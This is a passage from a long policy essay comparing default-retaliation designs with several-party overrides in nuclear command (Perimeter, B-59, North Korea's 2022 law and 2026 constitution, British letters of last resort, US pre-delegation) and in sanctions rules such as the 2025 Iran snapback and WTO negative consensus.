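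Russia's rule involves the same three offices as the opening example, and both require two officials to agree. If all three officials could be reached and made a decision, the two rules would give the same result, provided no single official's consent was essential. If two of them did not respond, Russia would not launch but the country in the example would. China's case shows how a rule that requires two people can come to require only one without anyone changing it. Singh (2018), in *Unchecked and Unbalanced*, nevertheless groups China with Israel, India and Pakistan as states that decide more collectively, and puts France among the highly centralised ones, so specialists disagree about how these arrangements work in practice.

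The closest parallel to a group override of a default comes from outside nuclear command. United Nations sanctions on Iran returned by default in 2025 after a Security Council vote failed to stop them.

### What happened on submarine B-59

The most famous story of a group preventing nuclear use comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American ships and aircraft were hunting B-59, a Soviet submarine carrying one nuclear torpedo. In the popular version, which History Hit's *Vasili Arkhipov* repeats, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, needed two other officers to agree before he could fire the torpedo. One of them was Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff.

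There is little evidence that such a rule existed. The National Security Archive (2012) reports that the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedoes if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. The Maritime Executive calls the instructions vague and adds that a designated officer on each submarine carried the only keys for loading the torpedo. The captain therefore needed that officer's help to load the torpedo, but may not have needed anyone's permission to use it.

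Accounts of the crisis also differ. In *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team, places the outburst underwater, after about four hours of heat, bad air and explosions against the hull. In his account, Savitsky, who had failed to contact the General Staff, shouted that war might already have started and ordered the torpedo made ready. He then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

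According to the National Security Archive (2022), the critical moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft were flying 20 to 30 metres above it with searchlights on and guns firing. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, said in 2012 that Savitsky believed he was under attack and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Ketov did not witness these events, and Arkhipov left his own role out of his only known public account.

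If Ketov's version is right, a blocked stairway helped to prevent a nuclear attack, because an order that doesn't get through has no effect under an authorisation rule. If retaliation were the default, the same obstruction could have delayed a cancellation. George Mason University's account largely credits luck. *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) concludes that unreliable communications and failing equipment may have led Soviet commanders who were cut off from Moscow to contemplate using nuclear weapons more than once.

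Arkhipov could help because he had seen something that Savitsky, the captain, had missed, and could reach him within moments. He also held the same naval rank as Savitsky, which probably made it easier to contradict him. But his success, like Petrov's, is only a single case.

### One decider or several

Wellerstein sets out the usual arguments for leaving nuclear decisions to one person. A state may have only minutes to act, especially if an enemy could destroy its weapons on the ground. If several people must agree, an enemy might try to kill one of them or count on them to hesitate. Some people also think a decision this grave needs a single mind. Wellerstein quotes a colleague's summary of the sociologist Georg Simmel's view that two people can get things done but three or more "gum up the works". Finally, a single civilian leader keeps the weapons out of military hands, and American presidents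 several times restrained more aggressive generals in the early Cold War.

Wellerstein takes the concerns about speed and credibility seriously but finds the arguments about civilian control and a single mind weaker. Requiring two civilians to consent would still be civilian control. The appeal to a single mind resembles Plato's defense of dictatorship, which argued that a ship needs one captain. Wellerstein thinks it is dangerous to let any one person decide to use nuclear weapons, because even a sane leader can make a terrible decision under pressure or on bad advice. He is also uneasy about relying on officers to disobey, and asks why a state that expects them to act as a check would not make that check formal.

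Wellerstein objects to small groups because they are prone to groupthink, and to large ones because each member may leave the responsibility to somebody else. In 1975 Jeremy Stone, then president of the Federation of American Scientists, proposed that a president should need approval from a majority of a committee of congressional leaders before using nuclear weapons first. Wellerstein doubts that so many people could agree, and thinks that trying to consult them could itself cause an international crisis.

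Retaliation by default reverses several of these arguments. A slow or divided group, which would weaken the threat if it had to order retaliation, strengthens the threat when it has to cancel. After a false alarm, however, a slow group might not cancel in time, and the missiles would also launch if each of five officials assumed that the other four would cancel.

Most American proposals for shared authority also exclude retaliation, which is what a default is meant for. Singh favours requiring a second member of the executive branch to agree to a launch, partly because officers would then not have to judge whether an order is legal. But the debate he reviews is mainly about stopping a president from using nuclear weapons first. Even critics of the present system typically accept that a president may respond to an attack without asking anyone, whereas a multi-party override would bind the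 president in that case.

Torges explains why a president might refuse a two-of-three override. He distinguishes safeguards that check the wisdom of orders given at the top from those that ensure the forces obey only genuine orders or that limit the damage from one compromised part. Commanders have good reason to want the latter, which protect their control. They often resist checks on their own decisions, and such checks usually need their consent. A president who accepted the override would give up the power to stop a nuclear war alone. If the president insisted on keeping that power, an enemy would again need to influence only one person.

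Officers lower in the chain of command also provide an informal check. Torges describes how they can question an order, carry it out slowly or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful, and how this check disappears as machines replace them. As long as people launch the missiles, a crew that doubts the alarm can still hold back after the override window has closed, and an attacker can hope that it will. A state can remove that hope by automating the launch, but it then depends entirely on the officials who verify the attack and the few who can cancel retaliation.

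## Nuclear systems that come close

Soviet planners once considered a system that would launch nuclear missiles automatically unless somebody sent an order to stop it. This is the closest known nuclear design to default retaliation with an override, but the Soviet Union apparently never deployed it in that form. Several systems that states did adopt share some of its features. How close each one comes depends on who arms it, what triggers it, what it does if nobody sends an order, and who can stop it.

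### How Perimeter worked

Soviet nuclear command was so centralised that a strike on Moscow might have prevented any retaliation. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter on the Soviet and Russian arsenals, the leader could order a launch only after the early-warning system had sent a "missile attack" signal. To strike first, the leader and the defence minister would have had to tell duty officers to send the signal manually. These safeguards made it harder for one person to start a war, but they required a leader who was alive and in contact with the forces.

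Soviet engineers began developing Perimeter in the 1970s to remove that weakness, and it entered service in the mid-1980s. Accounts differ on the details, but most recent ones support roughly this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the leader switched the system on, which gave permission in advance for retaliation.
2. Sensors monitored ground tremors, light, radiation and air pressure for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
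3. If the sensors detected explosions, the equipment tested whether it still had a live link to the General Staff, the high command of the armed forces. If the link worked and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system shut down.
4. If the link was dead, authority to launch passed to the officers on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
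5. If those officers chose to launch, they fired command rockets, which carried radio transmitters. For 20 to 50 minutes the rockets would broadcast launch orders and codes to the surviving missiles. Missiles in silos could then launch without their own crews doing anything.

The source for the shutdown times and the transfer of authority is Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces who helped develop the system.

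On this account, the leader armed Perimeter, and it triggered if there were explosions and it lost contact with the General Staff, who could therefore stop the process by staying in contact. Once it triggered, the decision passed to the bunker crew, and nothing launched if they refused or did nothing.

In the opening example, a minister who is alive, reachable and undecided counts towards a launch. Under Perimeter's link test, a General Staff in the same position would have held the launch back, because authority couldn't pass to the bunker while the link was working. The test could therefore distinguish leaders who couldn't answer from leaders who hadn't. A state could add a similar test to default retaliation and stop the countdown whenever enough of the people entitled to cancel were still in contact. Retaliation would still be automatic if the leaders were killed, but leaders who survived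 and stayed in contact would have to order it, so an attacker could leave them alive and hope that they would do nothing.

Requiring both explosions and a dead link also made an accident less likely. Suppose that in a crisis the chance of a false report of explosions is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of losing the link is 1 in 20. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 20,000. But a Soviet warhead exploding by accident near the General Staff's headquarters could have met both conditions at once. RAND, an American research organisation, treats the system falsely indicating an attack as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear conflict.

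### How automatic it was

The American nuclear specialist Bruce Blair brought the system to wide attention in the *New York Times*. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reconstructs an exercise of 13 November 1984 from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. American officials confirmed key details.

The General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, sent a "fail deadly" message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that unlock nuclear missiles, and it allowed the station to act by itself. The station then sent a launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a test area in Kamchatka.

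Blair wrote that in a real war, devices at the station would detect nearby explosions and the loss of contact with the General Staff, then form the launch order. A small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures", but everything else was automatic.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes a plan even closer to a pure default, which the Soviet Union rejected. The leader could have activated Perimeter's command station after the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would have launched automatically unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. This would have allowed retaliation even if the leader died, and a leader who survived could have cancelled it after a false alarm. However, nobody would have had to confirm the attack, and the account does not suggest that stopping the launch would have required several people to agree.

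The chapter adds that Soviet planners worried they might be unable to stop the process once it was running. This objection to an unreliable override would apply equally to the design in the opening example. According to the chapter, the command rockets as deployed needed a human order from the central command centre or one of the reserve centres.

Former Soviet officials contradicted one another. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, gathered interviews with them for the Pentagon:

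- Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, described a system that someone would activate in a crisis and that would then launch every missile automatically.
- Vitaly Katayev, who had advised the Communist Party leadership on arms policy, said the system was working by the early 1980s but was not completely automatic.
- Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine, said the Soviet military had considered automatic triggers and found them too dangerous.
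- Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a missile research institute, said Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had rejected the automatic design on Korobushin's advice.

If Surikov was right, the man who described an automatic system had argued against building one. The officials may have been describing different versions, or repeating what they had heard about a project that few people knew in full.

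In *The Dead Hand*, a history of the late Cold War, the American journalist David Hoffman agrees that the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic system and rejected it. In his account, three duty officers in the bunker had to decide whether to launch. By 2007, Blair was calling the system semi-automatic, although he still wrote in 2014 of an apparatus that "automated retaliation" (Blair, 2014).

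Blair's and Hoffman's accounts may be closer than they seem, since both describe a few people at the controls, though Blair's team follows procedures and Hoffman's officers decide whether to launch. Hoffman's version is more likely to be right, because Yarynich worked on the system and several people independently recalled that the automatic plan was dropped. But the evidence is thin. According to the chapter, there is almost no public information about Russian nuclear command, and its own account relies on earlier work by both Blair and Yarynich.

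### Whether the crew was a real check

The three officers could have refused to launch, but they would have had little reason to. They would have known that their leader had armed the system, that sensors had registered nuclear explosions and that nobody at the General Staff was answering. They probably couldn't have checked much of this from inside a sealed bunker. Petrov had reason to doubt the 1983 warning because it showed only five missiles, but a crew that sees only the system's own indicators has no such reason unless the indicators disagree.

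An officer who refused because revenge seemed pointless would have weakened the threat without making verification any better.

Perimeter also left the launch decision to fewer people. *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) reports that the Strategic Rocket Forces have almost 6,000 officers on duty. In an ordinary launch, many officers can question or delay the order. Perimeter's command rockets could bypass the missile crews and leave the choice to the people in the bunker.

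Ryabikhin's description of the early-warning system suggests that Soviet designers distrusted human operators. The satellite network was originally going to include a visual display so that an operator could help judge whether missiles were coming. The designers later removed this role, arguing that highly qualified experts had written and tested the algorithm, while an operator had less training and could be upset. The system now raises the threat level automatically. The operator separately reports that a warning has gone out, and can argue that superiors should block it. The warning therefore moves up the chain by default, and a person who doubts it has to object in time.

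The Soviet leadership chose to have a person give the order in Perimeter, which suggests that somebody thought a person might notice what the equipment missed. If Perimeter's designers had distrusted human judgment, they probably would not have wanted the bunker crew to second-guess the sensors.

### Why the Soviet Union kept it secret

In 1959 Khrushchev boasted about automatic rockets, long before any such system existed. His successors built something close to it and did not tell their enemies. American intelligence tracked the test launches of November 1984, but according to Blair they looked unremarkable at the time, so the successful test did not warn the people the system might have deterred.

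Knowledge of Perimeter spread slowly even after the Cold War. In ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, journalist Nicholas Thompson recalled telling former CIA director James Woolsey about the system. "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," Woolsey replied. Woolsey ran the CIA when Blair's article appeared in 1993, so he may have been unwilling to confirm what he knew.

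One explanation for the secrecy is that Perimeter was meant mainly for Soviet leaders. According to Yarynich, it protected them from hasty decisions, because a leader who received an unclear warning could switch Perimeter on and wait. Thompson accepts this view. If they are right, secrecy did not defeat the system's purpose, since the people who needed to know about it did.

Soviet leaders had reason to want such relief. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), Brezhnev took part in a 1972 exercise after hearing that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button, and that he asked the defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise.

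It is less clear that Perimeter changed how leaders would have behaved. Yarynich helped build it and may have wanted to present it favorably. The Soviet Union also adopted a policy of launching on warning, which Blair calls accident-prone. That policy puts leaders under the same pressure that Perimeter was supposed to remove. Danilevich said that better early warning and faster missiles had made automatic triggers unnecessary. On that account, Soviet planners solved the problem of decapitation largely by preparing to launch sooner.

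Secrecy may also have protected the equipment. Perimeter depended on a small number of bunkers, antennas and command rockets, and an enemy who knew about them could have made them early targets. The Soviet military was secretive about nuclear command in any case, and may never have weighed the loss of deterrence.

### Perimeter today

General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed to a Russian newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was still on combat duty. Ryabikhin writes that official sources reveal nothing about how it works, and he repeats an unconfirmed claim that its central component uses artificial intelligence. By most accounts the system is normally switched off and would come on only in a crisis.

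Perimeter's current condition is uncertain. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, warned that the system might become ineffective if the United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. The United States left the next year. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Vladimir Putin had urged officials to keep upgrading nuclear command systems, however modern they already were.

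In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, referred to the "Dead Hand", Perimeter's nickname, in an online exchange with President Donald Trump. On 1 August Trump announced that, in response, he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions. Soviet leaders had kept Perimeter secret. It was now part of a public threat, but there was still no official description of what would make it launch.

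### North Korea's law of 2022

North Korea has published a rule whose wording is close to default retaliation. The state news agency, KCNA, announced it in September 2022 in *Law on DPRK's Policy on Nuclear Forces Promulgated*. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly*, an analysis by specialists on North Korean nuclear command, quotes the main clause. If a hostile attack puts the nuclear command system "in danger", a strike must follow "automatically and immediately", according to a plan decided in advance.

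The trigger is much broader than in the opening example. The attack doesn't have to be nuclear, and the command system doesn't have to be destroyed. A conventional missile aimed at a headquarters or a cyberattack on military communications might qualify. The clause also doesn't specify who decides that command is in danger. Verification would be difficult in any case, because only Russia and the United States had full-scale missile-warning systems as of 2019, according to Ryabikhin.

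"Automatically" probably doesn't refer to a machine. *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* compares five ways in which North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, could keep his weapons usable after his death:

| Arrangement | Who decides to launch |
|---|---|
| Automatic | Kim, through an order prepared in advance |
| Devolution | A named successor |
| Delegation | Kim makes the decision, and officers choose how to carry it out |
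| Pre-delegation | Officers, if they lose contact with Kim |
| Hybrid | Officers for some battlefield weapons, and Kim for the rest |

In 38 North's analysis, North Korea's law is closest to the automatic arrangement. Kim would record or write an order, and his officers would carry it out if an attack threatened to remove him. Under the law, a nuclear command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, also assists him in making and carrying out the decision. People therefore remain involved, but 38 North thinks surviving officials are not meant to review the plan.

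Kim arms this arrangement by approving the plan, and danger to the command system triggers it. If everyone is silent, the law requires a strike, but somebody still has to send the order and crews still have to obey it. In this respect, it is like the Norwegian directive of 1949, which required officers to mobilise without waiting for the government. Kim could presumably stop the strike while he was alive and in contact, but the clause gives nobody else that power.

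An attacker might doubt that the order would get through. *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* suggests that Kim would probably keep tight physical control of his weapons in peacetime, perhaps by storing warheads apart from missiles. North Korea might then have nothing ready to launch if it were attacked by surprise. If Kim shares these doubts, he has a reason to use his weapons early in a crisis, before he loses them. Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, judges that the law clarified command arrangements but did not change the main principles of North Korean nuclear strategy, which had been in place since 2013.

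### What the 2026 constitution says

In May 2026, IBTimes UK's *North Korea Vows Immediate Nuclear Strike On Assassination Of Kim Jong Un* reported that North Korea's revised constitution required an automatic nuclear strike if enemies killed or incapacitated Kim. The constitution's article on nuclear command contains no such requirement.

The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) translates the amended text beside the earlier version. Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, who is Kim, and says he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation. Article 89 mentions neither assassination nor an automatic response.

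The institute's translation of the article uses "may", which makes delegation optional, although its discussion of the article uses "should". 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) also treats delegation as optional. The difference matters because, if Kim has to choose to delegate, killing him before he does so leaves nobody with authority under Article 89. The people who receive the authority also have to decide to use it, which makes the arrangement a form of pre-delegation.

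North Korea's parliament adopted the revision in March, but for months outsiders relied on a copy that the South Korean government had obtained. North Korea published the text online in November. Reddy (2026) found in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* that the published text confirmed the changes already reported. Cole (2026), in *North Korea drops new constitution*, cites a South Korean newspaper's judgement that it is in line with the earlier copy.

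Specialists disagree about how much changed. The Institute for the Study of War says this is the first time North Korea has mentioned delegation in connection with nuclear command. It thinks Kim may be responding to South Korean plans for precision strikes on his leadership, and to the difficulty of controlling weapons as he spreads them across more sites and vehicles. Han (2026), in *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates that the country had roughly 60 to 100 weapons in July 2026, with enough material for perhaps 7 to 18 more each year. It is harder to write one order in advance that suits a force of that size than one that suits a handful of missiles.

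*Quick Take*, by contrast, considers it highly probable that the article only makes existing plans public, and traces the delegation back to the 2022 law. But 38 North's 2022 analysis found nothing in that law to suggest that Kim meant to delegate launch authority. The article and the law can both apply, since Kim might delegate if he has time, and the plan decided in advance might take effect if he doesn't. Neither explains what should happen if the people with delegated authority want to hold back when the law requires a strike.

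### Britain's letters of last resort

Soon after taking office, each prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of Britain's four ballistic missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack kills the country's leaders. Each submarine carries its letter sealed in a safe. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

A commander would open the letter only after concluding that an attack had destroyed the British government. The checks reportedly include listening for BBC Radio 4. The prime minister's options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander, and placing the submarine under an ally's command.

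The prime minister therefore arms the system by writing the letter, and the loss of the government triggers it. If no orders come from London, the submarine's commander follows the decision the prime minister made in peacetime, which may be not to retaliate. No missile launches unless the commander and crew act. A surviving government could send new orders, but a commander who can still receive them should not have opened the letter. The letter is thus meant to take effect only when nobody can cancel it.

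Only the prime minister who wrote the current letter knows what it says. This uncertainty may be enough to deter an attack. An attacker who thinks there is a 25% chance that the letter orders retaliation and the crew obeys faces five times the 5% risk that was enough in the province example.

The main weakness is that a few people in a submarine would have to determine, with little outside information, whether their government still existed. Because the submarine could stay hidden for weeks, they would have far more time than the officials in the opening example, and could use it to look for other signs of life from Britain. They might not learn from the letter who had carried out the attack.

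### American pre-delegation and emergency rockets

In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower approved instructions that allowed some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him in time. Later presidents kept versions of the arrangement.

One version of the U.S. standing instructions for nuclear retaliation came close to a default. According to declassified notes from 1968, it called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even if only one of the two had attacked or the attack was conventional. President Lyndon Johnson narrowed the instructions that October so that commanders could respond to one country alone and would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

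Blair noted that the conditions for American pre-delegation resembled Perimeter's triggers, since both involved lost contact with national leaders and signs of nuclear explosions at home. He said the American arrangements lasted from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s, presumed in 1993 that they were still in effect, and urged the president to revoke them. He called them an American version of the doomsday machine, with less technology and more people allowed to launch.

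The president puts the arrangement into effect by signing the instructions, and can withdraw them while still in contact. But a commander still has to order the launch, so if none does, nothing launches, as under any authorisation rule.

A leader may be under pressure to launch even when the rules require a formal order. Blair cites General Lee Butler, a former commander of the American strategic forces, who said that a president in a crisis would need far more will to withhold an attack than to authorise one. If Butler was right, a president surrounded by prepared plans and urgent advice could experience retaliation as the default.

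The American Emergency Rocket Communications System had hardware much like Perimeter's. From the 1960s until 1991, the US Air Force kept rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. If an attack destroyed the normal communication lines, officers could record a launch order and fire a rocket to broadcast it to the surviving forces from high above the ground. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* calls Perimeter very similar, including its use of a rocket to pass on the launch command.

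The American rockets carried only orders that people had given, and no sensor could fire them. If no one with authority gave an order, there was no message to send, so leaders could hold back by doing nothing. The system protected communication without changing who had authority. Some American strategists have since proposed adding a system that could also decide whether to retaliate.

### Which features each system has

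None of these systems requires several people to agree in order to stop retaliation. Most take effect only when the leaders are dead or out of contact, so their designers had little reason to give those leaders joint power to cancel it. The rejected Soviet plan is an exception, because it would have waited for a stop order from leaders who might still have been alive.

| System | Commits to retaliation in advance | People confirm the attack | Retaliates if everyone is silent | Several people must agree to stop it |
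|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default retaliation with a multi-party override | Yes | Yes | Yes, once people have confirmed the attack | Yes |
| Perimeter with a deciding crew | Partly, because the leader gives permission in advance | Partly, because sensors detect explosions and the crew decides what to do | No | No |
| Perimeter as Blair described it in 1993 | Yes, once armed | No | Almost, because a small team still has to carry out mechanical steps | No |
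| Rejected Soviet plan | Yes, once armed | No | Yes | No known requirement |
| North Korea's 2022 law | Yes | Not specified | Yes on paper, but people must carry it out | No |
| Article 89 of North Korea's constitution | No, it only allows Kim to delegate | Not specified | No | No |
| British letters of last resort | Only if the letter orders retaliation | Yes, aboard the submarine | No | No |
| American pre-delegation | Usually only permission, though the instructions before October 1968 went further | Yes, by the commander | No | No |
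| Emergency Rocket Communications System | No | Not part of the system | No | No |

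## Sanctions that take effect unless a vote stops them

Three sets of economic rules have the multi-party override that the nuclear systems lack. Under each, punishment goes ahead unless several governments agree to stop it. The United Nations used one to bring back sanctions on Iran in 2025. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has one for retaliation in trade disputes, and the European Union (EU) has one for fining euro countries that borrow too much. Most of the record on all three is public.

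Sanctions take weeks or years to arrive, and governments can lift any that prove mistaken. The people voting are also alive and in contact with their capitals. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how leaders would behave with missiles in the air, or of how an override would work after an attack has killed the people entitled to use it. They are better evidence of what governments do when they have plenty of time and dislike a punishment they can't easily vote down.

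### How the Iran snapback works

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. If Iran later broke the deal, Russia or China could have vetoed new UN sanctions. The remedy was *snapback*, under which the old sanctions return by default. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) sets out the steps:

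1. A state that is party to the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the deal.
2. Within 30 days, the Council votes on a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member submits a draft within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council does not adopt the draft, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.
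4. The state that complained can stop the process before then by telling the Council that the issue is resolved.

The Council can adopt a resolution like this only if nine of its 15 members vote for it and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against. Normally, Russia could block sanctions on Iran by itself. Under snapback, the vote is on continuing the relief, so a Russian veto would bring the sanctions back. France, the United Kingdom or the United States could also bring them back by vetoing the resolution.

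An abstention doesn't count towards the nine votes the draft needs, so an undecided government helps to restore the sanctions, much as a silent official helps to launch the missiles under default retaliation. Refusing to hold the vote doesn't help Iran either, because the sanctions return whenever the Council fails to adopt the draft.

Verification is much weaker than in the opening example. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reports on Iran's compliance, but the countdown to sanctions starts when one state declares that it believes Iran is not complying. No one else has to confirm the accusation.

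Russia and China accepted this arrangement in advance. The UN Security Council's meeting record (2015) shows that all 15 members, including both, voted for the resolution.

The first attempt to use snapback failed because of a dispute over who was entitled to complain. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, but in August 2020 his administration sent the Council a notice, arguing that the resolution still named the United States as a participant. Most other members rejected the notice, and the Council's president declined to act on it. A month later the United States announced that the sanctions were back, but almost no other government agreed.

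### The votes of September 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the 30-day process on 28 August 2025, as The Algemeiner's *UN Security Council Decides Not to Lift Iran Sanctions* (2025) reports. The whole resolution, including snapback, was due to expire on 18 October, so they had to start by mid-September for the 30 days to end in time.

They used the window to bargain. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, they had offered to extend the resolution if Iran cooperated with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September, which Russia presented as real progress. France replied that Iran had still not resumed cooperation or disclosed the location of 450 kilograms of enriched uranium, which France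 called a minimal demand.

South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, put the required draft to a vote on 19 September. Mishra (2025), in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, lists four votes in favour, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia. Nine members voted against and two abstained. The draft was five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even if the three permanent members who voted against it had not opposed it.

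A week later Russia and China proposed extending the resolution for six months. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records the same result, with four in favour, nine against and two abstaining. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

Russia argued that the Europeans had no legal or procedural grounds for their complaint and had broken the deal themselves. China blamed the American withdrawal, which it said had forced Iran to reduce its compliance. Iran denied breaching the deal and called the snapback void. The British representative replied that the resolution required only that a participant give notice of what it believed to be serious non-performance.

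The British had the better argument about the wording. The resolution encourages the parties to use the deal's own dispute procedure first, but does not require this before they give notice. Whether it was wise to let an accuser start the countdown based on its own belief is a separate question, and Russia and China could have objected to that in 2015.

### Sanctions that Russia and China don't recognise

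The restored sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals and penalise missile development, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). China and Russia maintain that the resolution expired on 18 October 2025, ending all UN sanctions on Iran. Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025) reports that at a Council meeting that December, Russia rebuked Slovenia, then the Council's president, for convening members on a "non-existent agenda item".

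China and Russia could not stop the sanctions from returning, but enforcement still depends on a committee that decides by consensus. *Iran* (2026), by the independent organisation Security Council Report, describes how the two countries blocked the committee's first report in March 2026. The committee had received nine requests to exempt assets from the freeze, and China and Russia responded to each by writing that they did not recognise the committee or consider themselves bound by the sanctions.

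In April they rejected the candidates for a panel of experts that would have monitored violations, and apparently opposed an American request to update the sanctions list, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The dispute spread to the Council's other committees, and in August members still had not agreed on who would lead them that year, according to Massoud's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026).

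In 2026, the same split in the Security Council was enough to hold meetings on the Iran sanctions but not to extend the experts' mandate. In March, 11 members voted to hold a meeting, China and Russia voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The meeting went ahead, as did one that the United Nations recorded in June after an identical vote, because vetoes don't apply to procedural questions. On 17 September the Council split 11–2–2 again over extending the mandate of the expert panel, which had never had any members. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the Russian and Chinese vetoes ended the mandate.

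The United States has since looked for a way around the vetoes, as Massoud (2026) reported on 1 October in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*. The Associated Press mentions a possible model, the team that several governments set up to monitor sanctions on North Korea after a Russian veto ended UN monitoring in 2024.

It is hard to tell how much the restored sanctions have hurt Iran. An American ambassador, quoted in a VOA editorial that presents the US government's views, accused Russia of violating one of the restored resolutions by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. The sanctions have not brought inspectors back to verify Iran's uranium. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue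 to UN Security Council* (2026). But Iran had suspended cooperation in June 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and both countries attacked again in February 2026, so the effect of the sanctions is hard to separate from that of the wars.

Lifting the sanctions may be harder than restoring them was. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June 2026 that opened negotiations, but Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) points out that the divided Council would have to approve relief. A resolution to lift the sanctions would need nine votes, and any permanent member could veto it.

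### Trade retaliation at the WTO

If a country breaks WTO rules and doesn't fix the violation in time, the country that complained can ask permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs. Under Article 22.6 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the 1994 agreement that governs these cases, members must grant the request unless they decide by consensus to reject it. Any member at the meeting can block that consensus by formally objecting, including the country that made the request, so rejection is close to impossible.

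Trade lawyers call this *negative consensus*, an override rule that requires unanimity. No WTO meeting has ever used it to refuse a request.

Before 1995, all members had to agree to authorise retaliation, so the accused country could block it. In almost half a century they authorised it only once, in 1952, when they let the Netherlands restrict imports of American wheat flour.

The accused country can still dispute the size of the retaliation. Arbitrators, usually the trade experts who heard the original case, then decide how much would match the harm done, and the complainant has to wait for their decision before retaliating. Arbitrators have often cut the amount sharply.

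| Dispute | Complainant and accused | Annual retaliation requested | Annual retaliation allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas, 1999 | United States against the EU | $520 million | $191 million |
| Hormone-treated beef, 1999 | United States against the EU | $202 million | $117 million |
| Tax breaks for exporters, 2002 | EU against the United States | $4.04 billion | $4.04 billion |
| Online gambling, 2007 | Antigua and Barbuda against the United States | $3.44 billion | $21 million |
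| Meat labelling, 2015 | Canada against the United States | C$3.07 billion | C$1.05 billion |

The nuclear design lacks this useful safeguard. A state could combine a firm default with an independent judgement of how much retaliation the attack deserves, but only if it had time to make that judgement.

The WTO authorizes retaliation by default, but the complainant must still decide whether to retaliate. In that respect, the WTO's system resembles pre-delegation more than default retaliation. Ecuador won the right to retaliate against the EU over bananas in 2000 but never did. In the meat-labelling case, the US Congress repealed the rules for beef and pork within days of the arbitrators' decision, before Canada had imposed any tariffs.

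### Appeals that nobody can hear

A country has to lose its case before anyone can retaliate against it. Negative consensus applies here too, since members adopt a panel's ruling unless all of them agree not to. But under Article 16.4, if the loser appeals, members can't consider adopting the ruling until the appeal is over.

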